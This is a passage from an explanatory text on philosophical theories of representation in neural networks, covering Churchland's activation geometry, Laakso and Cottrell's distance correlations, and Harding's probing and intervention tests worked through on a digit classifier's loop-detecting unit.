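Paul Churchland located content in the geometry of the activation patterns. Network A's response to "Dogs have fur" is the point (21, 75, 73, 12) in a four-dimensional space, and every other sentence has its own point. On his view, a network's grasp of a category lies in the region that the category's examples occupy and in how near that region is to others, so no single unit needs a meaning.

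Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that positions in two networks can be compared only if the networks' axes can be. If two people's networks have different numbers of units, or units that respond to different things, we can't say that a point in one is near a point in the other, so the theory gives us no way to determine when two people share a concept. Matching the axes by what they mean would assume the meanings that the geometry was supposed to explain.

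Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell found a way round the first part of this objection in 2000. They compared distances within each network and never matched the axes. Take three digits in two small networks:

| Digit | Network with two units | Network with three units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| 7 | (1, 0) | (2, 2, 4) |
| 8 | (0, 4) | (2, 10, 2) |

In the first network, the distance from 1 to 7 is 1, from 1 to 8 is 4, and from 7 to 8 is about 4.1. In the second, the distances are twice as large: 2, 8 and about 8.2. The correlation between the two sets is therefore 1, although the networks have different numbers of units. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to classify colours, with several input codings and different hidden layer sizes, and found that these distances often correlated strongly between networks, which means that networks with different units had arranged the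 colours in much the same way.

Measuring the distances between points answers the objection that comparison is impossible, but it doesn't show what the points represent. If three digits were all the same distance apart, swapping their labels would leave every distance unchanged. Real arrangements are less symmetrical, but distances still show only how the points relate to one another.

The similarity might also come from the data. Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, raised a similar doubt about Jeffrey Elman's networks, which had learned to predict the next word and whose hidden activations fell into groups resembling nouns and verbs. Steven Finch and Nick Chater had obtained similar groups directly from statistics about which words occur near one another. A network whose activations form sensible groups may therefore only be reproducing a regularity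 in its input. The comparison with randomised networks, described in the previous section, would help to check this.

### Three tests for the loop unit

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding explains how to test experimentally for each of the three conditions introduced at the start (information, use and possible misrepresentation). She takes these conditions from what many theories of content share, rather than proposing a new theory.

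To test whether activations carry information about a feature, a researcher trains a probe on them and checks it on new examples. Unit 5 does well. Since 200 images in 1,000 have a loop at the top, our uncertainty about whether an image has one is 0.72 bits before we look at the unit. Knowing whether the unit is on removes about 0.49 bits of that uncertainty. This is the easiest test to pass, as the probes on randomised networks showed.

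To test use, the researcher makes the activation less informative about loops and checks whether the answers get worse *in the way the reading predicts*. Take an image of a 9 for which unit 5's activation is 0.9, and suppose the other units and the bias add −1.5 to the total for 9 and 1.2 to the total for 7. The totals are

9: (4 × 0.9) − 1.5 = 2.1

7: (−3 × 0.9) + 1.2 = −1.5

We now set the activation to 0.4 and assume that a loop is as likely to be present as absent at this value. The totals become 0.1 and 0, so the network barely distinguishes 9 from 7. We would expect this if it no longer had information about the loop, which is the main difference between the two digits. If it had classified the image as a 3 instead, its performance would also have got worse, but this would not have supported the loop reading.

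To test for misrepresentation, the researcher instead corrects the unit and checks whether the network's wrong answer becomes right. On a smudged 7, unit 5's activation is again 0.9, but the rest of the network adds −2.6 to the total for 9 and 2.7 to the total for 7. The totals are 1.0 and 0, so the network answers 9. When the researcher sets the activation to 0.1, a typical value for images with no loop, the totals change to −2.2 and 2.4, and the network answers 7. By Harding's criterion, unit 5 had misrepresented the smudge as a loop.

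If unit 5 represents "this pixel pattern", it was right about the smudged 7, because that image belongs to the set that turns the unit on. Unless someone interferes with the network, the unit can never be wrong about this property, so on this reading we can't attribute any of the classifier's mistakes to it. This is a good reason to prefer the reading "loop", and it comes from the experiment and the task, not from how the pictures look.

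Harding also requires each intervention to leave information about other properties roughly unchanged, which is difficult with a single unit. Unit 5's activation is one number that carries information about loops, the amount of ink in the upper half and whether the digit is an 8 or a 9, so changing it changes the information about all three. A researcher can separate some of these properties by choosing images carefully, for example by comparing closed and open loops with the same amount of ink. She could also intervene on all 16 activations in the layer and look for a direction that affects only one property. If no such intervention exists, Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which of two properties the activations represent.

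Her criteria also depend on a task that she stipulates. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general, because the same activations might represent a property in one task and not in another. The paper also rejects misrepresentation as a requirement, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. The choice of task is fairly natural for the digit classifier, since training rewarded only one thing. But a language model goes through several kinds of training, and people then use it for tasks that none of that training targeted.

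Even with the task fixed, we can still interpret unit 5 as representing either "8 or 9" or a closed loop. Some people write a 2 with a small closed loop at the top. Suppose such a 2 activates the unit, the network answers 9, and setting the activation to 0.1 changes the answer to 2. If the unit represents "8 or 9", its activation was wrong and the intervention corrected it. If it represents a loop, its activation was right and the fault lay in how the output layer used it, so the intervention produced the right answer by falsely signalling to the output layer that there was no loop.
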